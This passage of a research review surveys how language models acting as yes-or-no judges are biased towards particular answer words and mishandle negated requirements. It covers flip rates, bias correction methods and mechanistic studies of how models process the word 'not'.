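The mixture of pulls varied between models. Claude Sonnet 5 had a pull towards affirming of about 0.3, while only position influenced Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In the yes-or-no questions, both Gemini models favoured the option listed first, and every Claude model with a sizeable position pull favoured the last. Always putting "yes" first would therefore make the Gemini models look slightly more lenient than they are, and those Claude models slightly stricter. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 20 of the 23 versions still had at least one clear pull. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 are less complete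 than most because about a fifth of its yes-or-no answers failed the study's strict format check.

GPT-5.6-Luna's large pull towards affirming should be interpreted more cautiously than the word pulls. A model that affirms whatever it is asked should also say "yes" to both the "approve" and the "oppose" question, yet Luna's word pull was close to zero. Either an opposite pull towards the word "no" cancelled it, or Luna behaved differently when it had to answer in letters. Huang also replaced the approve/oppose pair with two fully rewritten questions, each asking about one of the two courses. Luna's pull towards affirming then shrank from +0.42 to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The word pulls of the two Claude models grew stronger, to −0.85 for Sonnet 4.5 and −0.58 for Haiku 4.5. Luna's result may therefore have come largely from the verbs "approve" and "oppose",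 while the Claude models preferred "no" under both wordings.

### Close cases and reasoning

All these pulls matter most when a model is nearly undecided. Huang measured each model's view of a dilemma separately, by asking it to rate how acceptable each course was on a numerical scale. The difference between the ratings gives a stance, θ, from −1 to +1. The probability of favouring a course then follows the curve

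p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, m is the strength of the pull, and s is how gradually the model moves from one choice to the other. The sign is plus when "yes" expresses support for the course and minus when "no" does.

For GPT-5.4-mini at low reasoning effort, the fitted word pull m is 0.21 and s is 0.26. On an evenly balanced dilemma, the curve predicts that the model favours the course of action 69% of the time if "yes" expresses support and 31% of the time if "no" does. When θ is 0.8, the two figures are 98% and 91%. If requirement checks work the same way, a test made only of obvious cases will miss most of a model's preference for a word. The preference will show up on borderline requirements, where an engineer most wants help.

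Reasoning before the answer weakened the largest pulls. With reasoning on, Sonnet 4.5's d with "yes" first moved 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the position pull (from −0.13 to −0.02) but did not remove the word pull. GPT-5.4-mini's d went from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort, so low-effort reasoning made it less consistent. Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99% of calls at low effort, so the setting doesn't always show whether a model reasoned.

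Huang also removed the answer words. The models wrote what they would do in their own words, and two other models judged which option each response chose. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both scored, and disagreed only over whether a response made a choice at all. The choices also matched the numerical ratings closely, with a median correlation of 0.87. A requirement checker could similarly write a conclusion for a second model to classify. That would reduce the influence of "yes" and "no", but it would not make a lenient checker stricter.

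### Correcting a lean without knowing its cause

In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested a correction on 12 open models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama3.1 families. The models leaned moderately towards "no" on four sets of yes-or-no questions, although half the right answers in each set were "yes". Typical questions were whether 2 plus 4 equals 6 and whether Julie, who has gone to the park, is in the bedroom.

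The method uses the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) that a model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word. It averages each over 100 sample questions with known answers, half of which are "yes". For each new question, it subtracts these averages from the model's two values and picks the word with the higher result. The table shows accuracy, with bias in brackets, before and after correction. Bias is how far the share of "yes" answers is from one half, so 0 is ideal and 0.5 means that the model always gives the same answer.

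| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B, base model | Llama-3.1-8B, tuned to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2% (0.20) → 86.6% (0.01) | 78.8% (0.16) → 84.6% (0.01) |
| Reading comprehension | 59.0% (0.41) → 87.9% (0.01) | 86.6% (0.13) → 88.7% (0.01) |
| Properties of things | 79.0% (0.19) → 87.0% (0.01) | 86.3% (0.04) → 86.3% (0.01) |
| Everyday situations | 65.9% (0.31) → 72.5% (0.02) | 75.0% (0.12) → 75.5% (0.02) |

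On reading comprehension, the base model gave the same answer to 91% of the questions. That answer was right for only half of the questions, so a model that gave it this often could score at most 59%. The base model did score 59%, so it must have been right nearly every time it gave the other answer. The correction then added 28.9 points by moving the threshold between "yes" and "no". Subtracting the averages shifts the balance between the two answers by the same amount on every question, so the model's ability to discriminate stays the same.

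Bhatt and Ivanova didn't separate a tendency to say the word "no" from a tendency to give a negative verdict. They didn't reverse the questions, so "no" was always the negative verdict. The correction works equally well whether a model avoids the word "yes" or requires too much evidence before confirming something.

They applied a correction calculated for one model, prompt or dataset to another, and counted it as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction. It succeeded in 22% of transfers between datasets and about 10% of those between prompts or models. A fixed preference for a word should carry over to a new dataset, so the lean probably depends on the material as well as the model. This evidence is indirect, because the 80% standard is strict and the transfers included multiple-choice questions.

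### Questions from real searches

Models can also lean towards "yes" on questions that people actually ask. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, collected 12,165 factual questions from Chinese search logs, 8,385 with the answer "yes" and 3,780 with the answer "no". Three language models, Qwen-Max, GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-R1, answered from memory with "yes", "no" or "uncertain". When it gave a definite answer, each model was right on more than 77% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes" and less than 65% of those whose correct answer was "no".

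The researchers connect this gap with earlier findings that language models tend to agree with users. But ordinary search engines had a much larger gap. The study simulated a user who reads down the results and accepts the first clear answer. That user was right on more than 88% of the "yes" questions but only 32% to 45% of the "no" questions. Taking the majority of the first three clear answers hardly helped with the "no" questions.

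A search engine returns pages rather than a "yes" or "no", so the content of those pages must explain at least part of its gap. Pages that repeat a popular belief may be easier to find than pages that refute it, and models trained on such pages could learn the same imbalance. Part of the gap could also come from the measurement, because three language models classified each page as a "yes" or a "no" and may have been biased towards "yes".

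The figures for the language models have further weaknesses. They leave out uncertain answers, and Qwen-Max gave a definite answer to only 43% of the questions. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the models tested, but it had also produced the reference answers, using passages that human annotators had marked as containing the answer. Above all, nobody reworded the questions, so "yes" always confirmed what the user had asked about. To distinguish a lean towards the word "yes" from a lean towards confirming the claim, researchers would have to ask each question in a reversed form too, so that "yes" is the right answer half the time for true claims and half the time for false ones.

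## What happens when the requirement is reworded as a negation?

Six low-cost models changed their verdicts in about one case in eight when a requirement was reworded as a negation, even though its meaning stayed the same. In another test, the negation reversed the requirement's meaning, and a small model usually kept the same verdict when it should have changed it. Some of these errors probably have causes other than the negation.

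### Negations that keep the meaning

Han and Kim ran the most detailed test of rewordings that keep the meaning. They took 12 requirements for how a counsellor should behave and wrote each one in four forms. For the requirement about a closing summary, the forms were roughly these:

| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Affirmative | The counsellor summarises the conversation in the final turn. |
| Negated | The counsellor does not finish the final turn without summarising the conversation. |
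| Conditional | If the client has not said that no summary is needed, the counsellor summarises the conversation in the final turn. |
| Exception | The counsellor summarises the conversation in the final turn. This does not apply if the client has said that no summary is needed. |

The affirmative and negated forms are meant to be equivalent, and so are the conditional and exception forms. Each form was written in Korean and English, which made 96 items. Six low-cost models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with the larger Claude Opus 5.5 as a reference, applied these items to 60 emotional-support dialogues translated into Korean and to 144 short invented dialogues that tested borderline situations. The possible verdicts were "met", "violated" and "not applicable". Each of the seven models received 7,392 requests, 51,744 in total.

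Models from different companies agreed with each other less on negated items than on affirmative ones. The table shows their average agreement as Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Dialogues and language of the items | Affirmative | Negated | Conditional | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support dialogues, Korean | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
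| Support dialogues, English | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Invented dialogues, Korean | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Invented dialogues, English | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Han and Kim also report that the odds of two models disagreeing were 5.6 times as high for complex items as for affirmative ones. That figure combines the negated, conditional and exception forms, so it doesn't measure the effect of negation alone. On the invented dialogues with English items, the models agreed more on negated items than on conditional items or exceptions.

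Han and Kim also counted "flips", cases where one model gave different verdicts on two equivalent items, because agreement between models doesn't show whether any one model is consistent. The six low-cost models flipped between the affirmative and negated forms in 14.1% of cases with Korean items and 12.1% with English ones. Between the conditional and exception forms, the rates were 14.9% and 11.0%, so moving an exception from the start of a requirement to the end changed verdicts about as often as adding a double negative.

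The models differed widely. The table gives flip rates on the invented dialogues, apparently for both kinds of pair together. The last column shows how consistent each model's answers were when it received exactly the same request three times, on a scale similar to Cohen's κ.

| Model | Flips, Korean | Flips, English | Agreement with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.8% | 5.6% | 0.97 |
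| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.3% | 2.8% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 11.5% | 5.2% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.6% | 7.3% | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 10.1% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 24.3% | 9.7% | 0.74 |

With English items, the six models flipped an average of 6.8% of the time here, well below the 11% to 12% across all dialogues. They must therefore have flipped more often on the support dialogues, which were longer and came with 12 items to judge at once. A test made only of short, clean examples could make a judge look more consistent than it will be in use.

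Some flips would have happened without any rewording because the models are inconsistent. If two runs of GPT-5.4 nano would agree half the time by chance, its self-agreement of 0.74 means they gave different verdicts about 13% of the time. That could account for about half of its 24.3% flip rate with Korean items. Rewording of any kind may also cause flips. When Han and Kim compared the Korean and English versions of the same affirmative item, the models changed their verdicts in 10.8% of cases, even though neither version contained an added negative. Han and Kim did not include a control that reworded affirmative items in the same language without negating them, so it is unknown how much of the 14.1% and 12.1% comes from negation.

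Claude Opus 5.5 flipped its verdict much less often than the other models. On the invented dialogues, it gave different verdicts to affirmative and negated items in 3.5% of cases with Korean items and in none with English ones. It is larger than the other models and could reason before answering, while the others had reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. Either difference could explain the result. About 9.5% of its verdicts are missing, mostly because it reached the output limit before finishing, and those may have been the harder cases.

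Some flips may not be errors, because some of the pairs are not quite equivalent. One affirmative item says that the counsellor asks about the client's situation before giving the first piece of advice. Its negated version says that the counsellor does not give the first piece of advice without having asked. If the counsellor asks nothing and gives no advice, the negated version is true, but the affirmative version is arguably false. Seven of the 12 negated items say that the counsellor "does not end the conversation without" doing something. A strict reader could count these as met whenever the client ends the conversation. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) argues more generally that if readers can legitimately interpret two paraphrases differently, different answers are not evidence of failure.

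Claude wrote all the items, and no person reviewed them before the experiment. Han and Kim checked the translations by having two models translate the items back. GPT-5.4 nano mistranslated three items, all of them negated. The two best results also came from Claude models, and text written by a related model may be easier for them to interpret.

### What a flip rate says about errors

For two wordings that really do mean the same thing, the flip rate sets a minimum error rate. Let f be the flip rate, and let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates on the affirmative and negated wordings. Every flipped case contains at least one error, so

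e₁ + e₂ ≥ f

(e₁ + e₂) / 2 ≥ f / 2

For example, 14 flips in 100 cases mean at least 14 errors among 200 verdicts, or 7%. The mean error rate over the two wordings was therefore at least about 7% with Korean items and 6% with English ones. This holds even if some flips are random, because one of the two verdicts is still wrong.

The real error rate may be much higher. When there are only two possible verdicts, the mean error rate is exactly f / 2 + b, where f is the flip rate and b is the share of cases in which the judge is wrong on both wordings. A judge that always decides the original requirement is met, whichever wording it sees, never flips, but it is wrong half the time if half the requirements are unmet. Sonnet's low flip rate therefore doesn't prove that it was more accurate than the other models.

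A flip rate also can't show whether negation makes a judge stricter or more lenient. Suppose two judges make no mistakes on 50 met and 50 unmet requirements when the wording is affirmative. When the wording is negated, one judges 14 of the met requirements to be unmet, and the other judges 14 of the unmet ones to be met. Both have a flip rate of 14%, but the first would give an engineer false alarms and the second would miss faults. Han and Kim had no human verdicts to compare with the models', so their results don't distinguish the two cases.

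### Negations that reverse the meaning

When a negation reverses a requirement, a model that gives the same verdict as before is making an error. In an older example from the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), Llama-2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

Bagaria and colleagues tested this on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that marks chatbots' replies against criteria written by clinicians. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote a reversed version of one criterion for each conversation, and the researchers checked the pairs by hand. Qwen2.5-7B then judged each reply against both versions. Its verdict changed in 16.8% of cases when Gemma-7B wrote the replies and 32.2% when Llama-3.1-8B did.

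Nearly all the unchanged verdicts were "violated" for both versions of the criterion. If the two versions are exact opposites, only one is met, so an unchanged verdict always includes one error. That error is a false denial if both verdicts are "violated" and a false confirmation if both are "met". Bagaria and colleagues don't report which verdicts were correct, but their counts still set limits on the judge's accuracy.

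| Author of the replies | Verdict changed | "Met" twice | "Violated" twice | Highest possible confirmation accuracy | Highest possible denial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 168 | 8 | 824 | 17.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 322 | 31 | 646 | 35.3% | 96.9% |

The judge reaches these maximums only if both verdicts were right whenever it changed its verdict. Even then, its mean error rate would be 42% for Gemma's replies and 34% for Llama's. But with these accuracies, d′ would be about 1.5 for both sets of replies, and c would be 1.7 for Gemma's and 1.1 for Llama's. So the results are compatible with a judge that can tell met from unmet criteria to some extent, but has such a high threshold for confirming them that it denies most criteria in either form. A judge that ignored the negation would also keep its verdict, so we can't tell from the low rate of changes which explanation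 is right.

Another experiment in the same study suggests that the judge was weak even without negation. Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one reply that satisfied it and one that violated it. Qwen judged both replies correctly in 37.7% of the 493 pairs and both incorrectly in 17.8%. It called both satisfactory in 21.7% and both unsatisfactory in 22.7%. Its accuracy was thus about 59% for confirmation and 60% for denial, which gives a d′ of only 0.5. Some of the replies may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, but we can't learn much about negated criteria from a judge this inaccurate on ordinary ones.

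The result for reversed criteria also depends on how Mistral reversed them, because a criterion and its reversal can both be unmet. If half the sensors have a backup, both "every sensor has a backup" and "no sensor has a backup" are unmet. Similarly, a reply that mentions no dose satisfies neither "names the correct dose" nor "names a wrong dose". If many of the reversed criteria were like this, "violated" was often the right answer for both versions, and the judge's true error rate could be lower than the minimums above.

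Bagaria and colleagues also found that words such as "not" and "fail" were more common in criteria that the judge called violated. A classifier given the wording of the criteria but not the replies could predict the judge's verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88. Negative words may make the judge more likely to give a negative verdict, but the association could also appear if the judge interpreted every criterion correctly. HealthBench includes criteria that describe faults, such as failing to recommend urgent care, and a decent reply won't match those descriptions.

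### When "not" also changes the answer word

Reversing a requirement usually changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no" or vice versa, so a model's preference for one word can look like trouble with negation. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects better than most studies. It tested nine open models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, on 37,294 yes-or-no questions about short legal, financial and medical texts. In one text, someone wants to sue a large chain and doesn't know which office to name in the claim. The right category is "courts", and one wrong category is "consumer".

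| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Is this a courts question? | yes |
| This is not a courts question, correct? | no |
| Is this a consumer question? | no |
| This is not a consumer question, correct? | yes |

Most of the models were more accurate when the correct answer was "yes", whether the question named the right category or a wrong one. Adding "not" therefore lowered their accuracy on right categories but raised it on wrong ones. If negation only made questions harder, accuracy should have fallen on both. The two Phi models were exceptions on the wrong categories.

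The negated questions end in "correct?", which encourages agreement and may have produced some of the extra "yes" answers. A "no" to "This is not a courts question, correct?" is also ambiguous, since it could mean "no, that's wrong" or "no, it isn't a courts question". Braun's "do you disagree" questions have a similar weakness, because answering "no" means agreeing.

Average accuracy on the yes-or-no questions was between 52% and 61%, not much better than the 50% a model would score by always answering "yes". Kim and colleagues also report that no model answered every question about any text correctly, but each text had about 63 questions on average. Even a model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 63 right for only about 4% of texts. Some of the errors came from not knowing the right category, since the models were right 55% to 62% of the time when a neutral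 question let them choose from four categories.

The wording of a negation can matter as much as the negation itself. Hasan and colleagues compared questions such as "Is it incorrect that ...?" and "Is it not correct that ...?", which ask the same thing. Accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between the two forms, possibly because the second can sound like an invitation to agree. Testing a model with only one form could therefore lead to a very different conclusion than testing it with the other.

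To find out whether negation causes more false confirmations or more false denials, a tester needs both accuracies for each wording, but few studies report them. Han and Kim measured consistency, while Bagaria and colleagues counted changed verdicts without recording which were right. Catalán Gris and Gerdes used only false negated grammar statements, so they couldn't measure how often GPT-5.2 would confirm a true one. Hasan and colleagues give separate accuracies, but they negated the question rather than the requirement. *FramingQA* covers all four combinations, although its task is to classify texts and its wording favours "yes".

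### Right explanation, wrong verdict

A judge can get the facts right and still return the wrong verdict. In one of Han and Kim's invented dialogues, the counsellor summarised the conversation in the final turn. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly called the affirmative item met in both English and Korean, and the negated item met in English. It called the Korean version of the negated item "violated" and gave as its reason that the counsellor *had* summarised the conversation, which is true but means the item was met. That verdict would have been right if the rule had been "the counsellor does not summarise", so Haiku seems to have missed one of the two negatives.

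This happened repeatedly with the closing-summary requirement. In 25 combinations of model and dialogue, the verdict changed between the affirmative and negated items in Korean but not in English. In 23 of the 25, the verdict on the negated Korean item was the opposite of the verdicts on the other three items. Agreement between companies' models on this item was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Agreement was also low, at 0.11, on a negated Korean item about referring the client to a professional, compared with 0.92 in English. On seven of the 12 requirements, however, the gap between Korean and English was small, and neither language had consistently higher agreement. Each figure comes from only 12 dialogues, but the pattern suggests that a few badly understood sentences caused much of the drop in agreement on negated Korean items.

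*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), a study of whether clearer criteria make judges agree, gives another example, in English. It describes a HealthBench criterion that a reply passes only if it does not ask the user for more information. Han and Kim tested the criterion on an invented user who wanted to know where to collect a printed document and had already named the desk. The bad reply only asked which desk the directory named and which document the user was collecting.

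Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the reply should fail because it asked follow-up questions, but marked the criterion as met. Its explanation ended with the statement that "met" meant the reply failed the requirement. A missing instruction can't explain this mistake, because the criterion stated that any failed step should produce the value "false". GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning turned off, also passed the bad reply, but it returned only a score, so the reason for its error is unknown.

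The example is harder to interpret because Han and Kim write that Haiku's explanation came before its verdict, but the output they print has the verdict first. If Haiku did answer in that order, it may have given the wrong verdict and then written an explanation to reconcile it with the reply. In the counselling study, by contrast, the prompt required the reason first, so Haiku had already written the correct fact when it inverted the closing-summary verdict.

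Asking for a reason first still helped overall in the counselling study. On comparable requests, it raised agreement between companies' models from 0.55 to 0.64 for Korean items and from 0.71 to 0.78 for English ones. But because the reasons look right, a person will miss an inverted verdict unless they check that each reason supports the verdict beside it. Neither study reports how often a correct reason accompanied a wrong verdict. GPT-4o rarely contradicted itself in this way in Jin and Chen's code tests, where the requirements were not negated.

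### Rubric items that describe faults

Haiku's mistake with the follow-up questions may reflect a confusion built into many rubrics. A rubric can discourage follow-up questions by rewarding replies that don't ask them, or by describing them as a fault and subtracting points. Suppose the item is worth five points either way.

| Rubric item | Reply asks follow-up questions | Reply asks none |
|---|---|---|
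| "Asks no follow-up questions", +5 | unmet, 0 points | met, +5 points |
| "Asks follow-up questions", −5 | met, −5 points | unmet, 0 points |

Judged correctly, either item puts the better reply five points ahead. But "met" means the reply did well on the item that rewards restraint and badly on the item that describes a fault. A judge that assumes "met" always means "good" will get the fault item backwards and put the worse reply five points ahead.

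Published prompts give judges different rules for criteria that forbid something and criteria that describe bad behaviour. The prompt in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) counts a prohibition as met only if the forbidden thing is absent. The prompt in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) counts a description of bad behaviour, such as being too wordy, as met only if the reply behaved that way. The rules are compatible because each follows the literal wording of the criterion. Haiku may have confused them when it said that "met" meant failure, which is true for a description of bad behaviour but not for the prohibition it was applying. This explanation of its error is plausible but untested.

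*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal questions, has the most detailed instructions. Legal experts wrote its 12,337 rubric items, each worth between −10 and +10 points. Items with negative values describe faults. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, checks one item at a time and returns "true" if the answer matches the item's description. A separate calculation then adds up the points of the items marked "true".

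The prompt approaches faults in several ways:

- It tells the judge to decide whether the description fits, not whether the answer is good.
- It gives two worked examples. An accurate answer gets "false" for "provides clearly wrong or misleading legal information", and a concise one gets "false" for being verbose.
- It warns that an item describing a fault may also mention what a good answer would do, and that the judge should use this only to understand the fault.
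- It ends by telling the judge whether the current item is negative.

The warning about good features matters for items such as one worth −8 points that applies if the answer accepts that two people had agreed a loan "without questioning that characterization". A good answer questions whether there was a loan. A judge that looks for this questioning and returns "true" when it finds it will wrongly deduct eight points from the good answer. The same judge would probably fail to deduct them from an answer that accepts the loan without question.

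A judge that is too ready to answer "met" awards too many points on ordinary items and deducts too many on items that describe faults. These errors can partly cancel in the total, so a reasonable overall score may hide mistakes in both directions.

Three legal experts checked the judge on six models' answers to 50 of the questions. On average, the judge and an expert gave the same verdict on 79.4% of items, with a Cohen's κ of 0.59. Chen, Li and colleagues don't give separate figures for items that describe faults, and they didn't run the judge without the special instructions. The instructions are sensible, but we don't know how many inverted verdicts they prevent.

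## Why do models mishandle negation?

Suppose a station has a backup battery, and a model acting as judge answers "yes" when asked whether the requirement "the station has a backup battery" is met, but also answers "yes" for "the station has no backup battery". Three faults could produce the second, wrong answer. The model may ignore the word "no". The word may affect the model, but too little to change the answer. Or the model may work out that the negated requirement is unmet and then choose the wrong word for its answer.

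Researchers can't distinguish these faults by looking at the answers alone. They also have to look at the probabilities the model gives to each answer and at its internal activity.

| Fault | Effect of "no" on the balance between the two answers | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Negative not registered | none | internal activity hardly changes |
| Negative too weak | the balance moves the right way, but not far enough | amplifying the internal change corrects the answer |
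| Verdict badly expressed | may move either way | a classifier can read the right verdict from the internal activity |

Most of the evidence so far suggests that negation affects models only weakly or that they express their verdicts badly. Few results suggest that they overlook the negation altogether.

### Repeating the original answer

The most detailed study is *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026). They took questions from six benchmarks (two on factual knowledge, two on reasoning and two on images) and negated them with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of India?" became "What is not the capital of India?" After a model screened out unclear or ungrammatical questions, 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions remained. Eight models answered the two questions in each pair separately. When a model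 answered the original question correctly, Yoon and colleagues checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated one. They excluded pairs where the original answer was wrong.

Gemma 3-27B repeated its answer least often, 37% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B most often, 71% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52%. When models changed their answer, 87% to 98% of the new answers were of the right kind, such as another city.

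Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, although the strength of this link varied. They also tended to give certain answers to negated questions. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, a model was more likely to repeat its original answer if that was the answer it tended to give to negated questions.

These rates probably overstate how often models would misread a negated requirement. "What is not the capital of India?" is a strange question, so a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a slip. There is less reason to do so with an ordinary requirement such as "The valve shall not open during launch."

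### How "not" changes the answer

Yoon and colleagues studied what happens inside the models using activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one prompt into its processing of another to see how the answer changes. They began with cases in which Gemma 3-12B had successfully changed its answer. Information about "not" mostly travelled first to the words that specify the kind of answer ("the capital of") and then to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. The direct route from "not" to the end of the prompt had almost no effect.

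Negation shifted the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt in a similar direction for very different questions. Yoon and colleagues call the average shift the negation signal. When they subtracted it in a middle layer, the share of cases where Gemma gave its original answer rose from 5% to 42%. The effect was similar in Gemma 3-4B (14% to 40%) but much smaller in Qwen3.5-9B (1% to 12%). Llama-3.1-8B showed no effect at the layer used for this comparison. The evidence for one shared signal is much stronger for Gemma than for Qwen or Llama.

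In later layers, the model suppresses the original answer and promotes an alternative. For "What is not the capital of Spain?", some attention heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Others attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Certain neurons then favour a particular candidate, such as "Paris".

Resetting five heads and 256 neurons to the values they had without negation restored Gemma's original answer in 56% of cases. It undid 35% of negation's effect on the balance between the two answers, compared with 2% for randomly chosen components. The neurons seem to work more by suppressing the original answer than by promoting the alternative. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the neurons' response to negation, the original answer became much less likely, and the alternative also became slightly less likely.

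### Why the correction falls short

The same changes occurred when Gemma wrongly repeated its answer, but they were weaker. In one head, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% in successful cases and from 38% to 17% in failures.

Yoon and colleagues then tried to fix 606 of these failures. Blocking what five heads retrieved from those words reduced repetition only from 100% to 95%. Doubling the neurons' response reduced it to 59%, and doing both reduced it to 58%. In the three other models they tested, doing both left repetition at 54% to 67%. Strengthening the correction changed the answer in some cases, so some failures come from a correction that is too weak. But more than half remained in every model, so this may not be the only cause.

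The link with confidence is also unexplained. Yoon and colleagues tested whether the model retrieves the original answer more strongly in the cases where it later repeats it, by measuring how much the relevant heads supported that answer before negation. They found no sign of stronger support in the failures for any of the four models, and in Gemma 3-4B the support was weaker.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, also found that models register the negative, but they attribute the errors to a competing process. They gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ...", with and without the "not", and compared the probabilities of two possible next words. The models gave the right word the higher probability for 92% to 97% of the prompts without a negative but only 45% to 58% of those with one. Yet adding the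 negative shifted the relative probabilities in the right direction in 95% to 98% of pairs. This measure counts even tiny shifts, but the result makes it unlikely that the models miss the negative completely.

Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention in the middle and later layers, which promoted words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog". Disabling attention from a chosen layer onwards raised accuracy on the negated prompts to between 64% and 69%. They chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. This explanation is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' account, because a correction can fail when it is weak or when the opposing effect is strong.

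### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It works with logits, the scores that a model converts to probabilities. For each question, it takes the change that negation already causes and multiplies it by β:

target logits = original logits + β × (negated logits − original logits)

The method picks the smallest β, starting from 1, at which some alternative leads the original answer by as much as the original answer led its nearest rival before negation. Suppose the logits are 10 for "Madrid" and 6 for "Paris" without the "not", and 8 and 7 with it. Negation cuts Madrid's lead by 3, from 4 to 1. For "Paris" to lead by 4, the total change must be 8, so β is 8/3 (about 2.7). A more confident original answer requires a larger reversal. Training then teaches the model to match the target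 and penalizes it for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B on one of the factual benchmarks, PopQA. On new PopQA questions, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97%, and on the other five benchmarks it rose from 47% to 85%. The average score on four tests of general ability barely changed (78.0% to 77.7%).

Ordinary fine-tuning on alternative answers achieved similar rates, but the model kept repeating the same few alternatives. Two methods that penalised the original answer changed even more answers, but roughly half of the new ones were of the wrong kind. Yoon and colleagues also report that ALiT helped when the original answer was the model's favourite. However, the rates they give for this comparison, 40% for favourites and 67% for other answers, are hard to reconcile with the overall rates of 85% and 97%.

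### Yes-or-no questions about negated claims

In two studies from 2025, models had to give verdicts, which is closer to requirement checking, but the models were smaller or older. In *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, Kim, Koo and Lim (2025) turned trivia questions with supporting documents into four kinds of task, one of which used pairs of yes-or-no questions. In one pair, the first question asked whether Jimi Hendrix had burned his guitar at a 1967 festival, and the second asked the same about "{not Jimi Hendrix}", meaning someone else. In every pair, the right answer was "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second.

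The table shows how often each model said "yes". The last column covers only questions whose original version the model answered correctly, and is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | "Yes" to original | "Yes" to negated | "Yes" to both | "Yes" to both, if original was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 43% | 31% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 43% | 38% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 91% | 34% | 32% | 35% |
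| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 53% | 50% | 55% |

Kim, Koo and Lim conclude that GPT-3.5 was the least prone to this error because it said "yes" to both questions least often. But it got the fewest original questions right, which gave it fewer chances to make the error. Counting only the original questions each model got right, Mistral repeated "yes" least often.

Negation reduced "yes" answers by 33 to 57 percentage points, so the models often detected it. The remaining errors are harder to explain because "no" was the right answer to every negated question. A model that missed the negation and a model biased towards the word "yes" would both wrongly answer "yes".

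Across the four tasks, models repeated answers more often when the answer was a well-known person or thing, which is consistent with the link to confidence. Prompting models to reason step by step changed the yes-or-no results by less than five points and made GPT-3.5 worse. Training models to reason at greater length helped much more on open-ended questions, cutting repetition in Qwen2.5-7B from 47% to 17%. In one example, the trained model identified the footballer who had been sent off, detected that the question was about who had *not* been, and named someone else. A debate between three models reduced repetition on the yes-or-no questions to 6%.

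Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, found a different pattern. They asked four small models whether a text contained a hallucination, meaning a claim that contradicts the supplied information or known facts. GPT-4o added one "not" to each text to reverse the correct verdict. The resulting dataset, NegHalu, had 1,950 pairs after GPT-4o and the researchers checked it. The table covers 462 sentences from biographies, half of them accurate, both before and after negation.

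| Model | Called hallucinated, before | Called hallucinated, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 54% | 92% | 62% | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36% | 89% | 68% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 62% | 65% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89% | 99% | 59% | 50% |

All four models called a larger share of sentences hallucinated after negation, and the increase was steep for three of them. A model that ignored "not" would have called the same share hallucinated both times. These models seem to treat "not" as a sign that something is wrong with a sentence, which none of the three explanations quite covers.

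The models also leaned strongly toward denial on 1,200 questions, dialogues and summaries. If "met" means free of hallucinations, their confirmation accuracy on the negated versions was 6% to 31%, and their denial accuracy was 70% to 96%. Some of these denials may be defensible, because a negated answer can be true without being useful. For example, if the question is which country Lima is in, "not France" is true but doesn't answer it.

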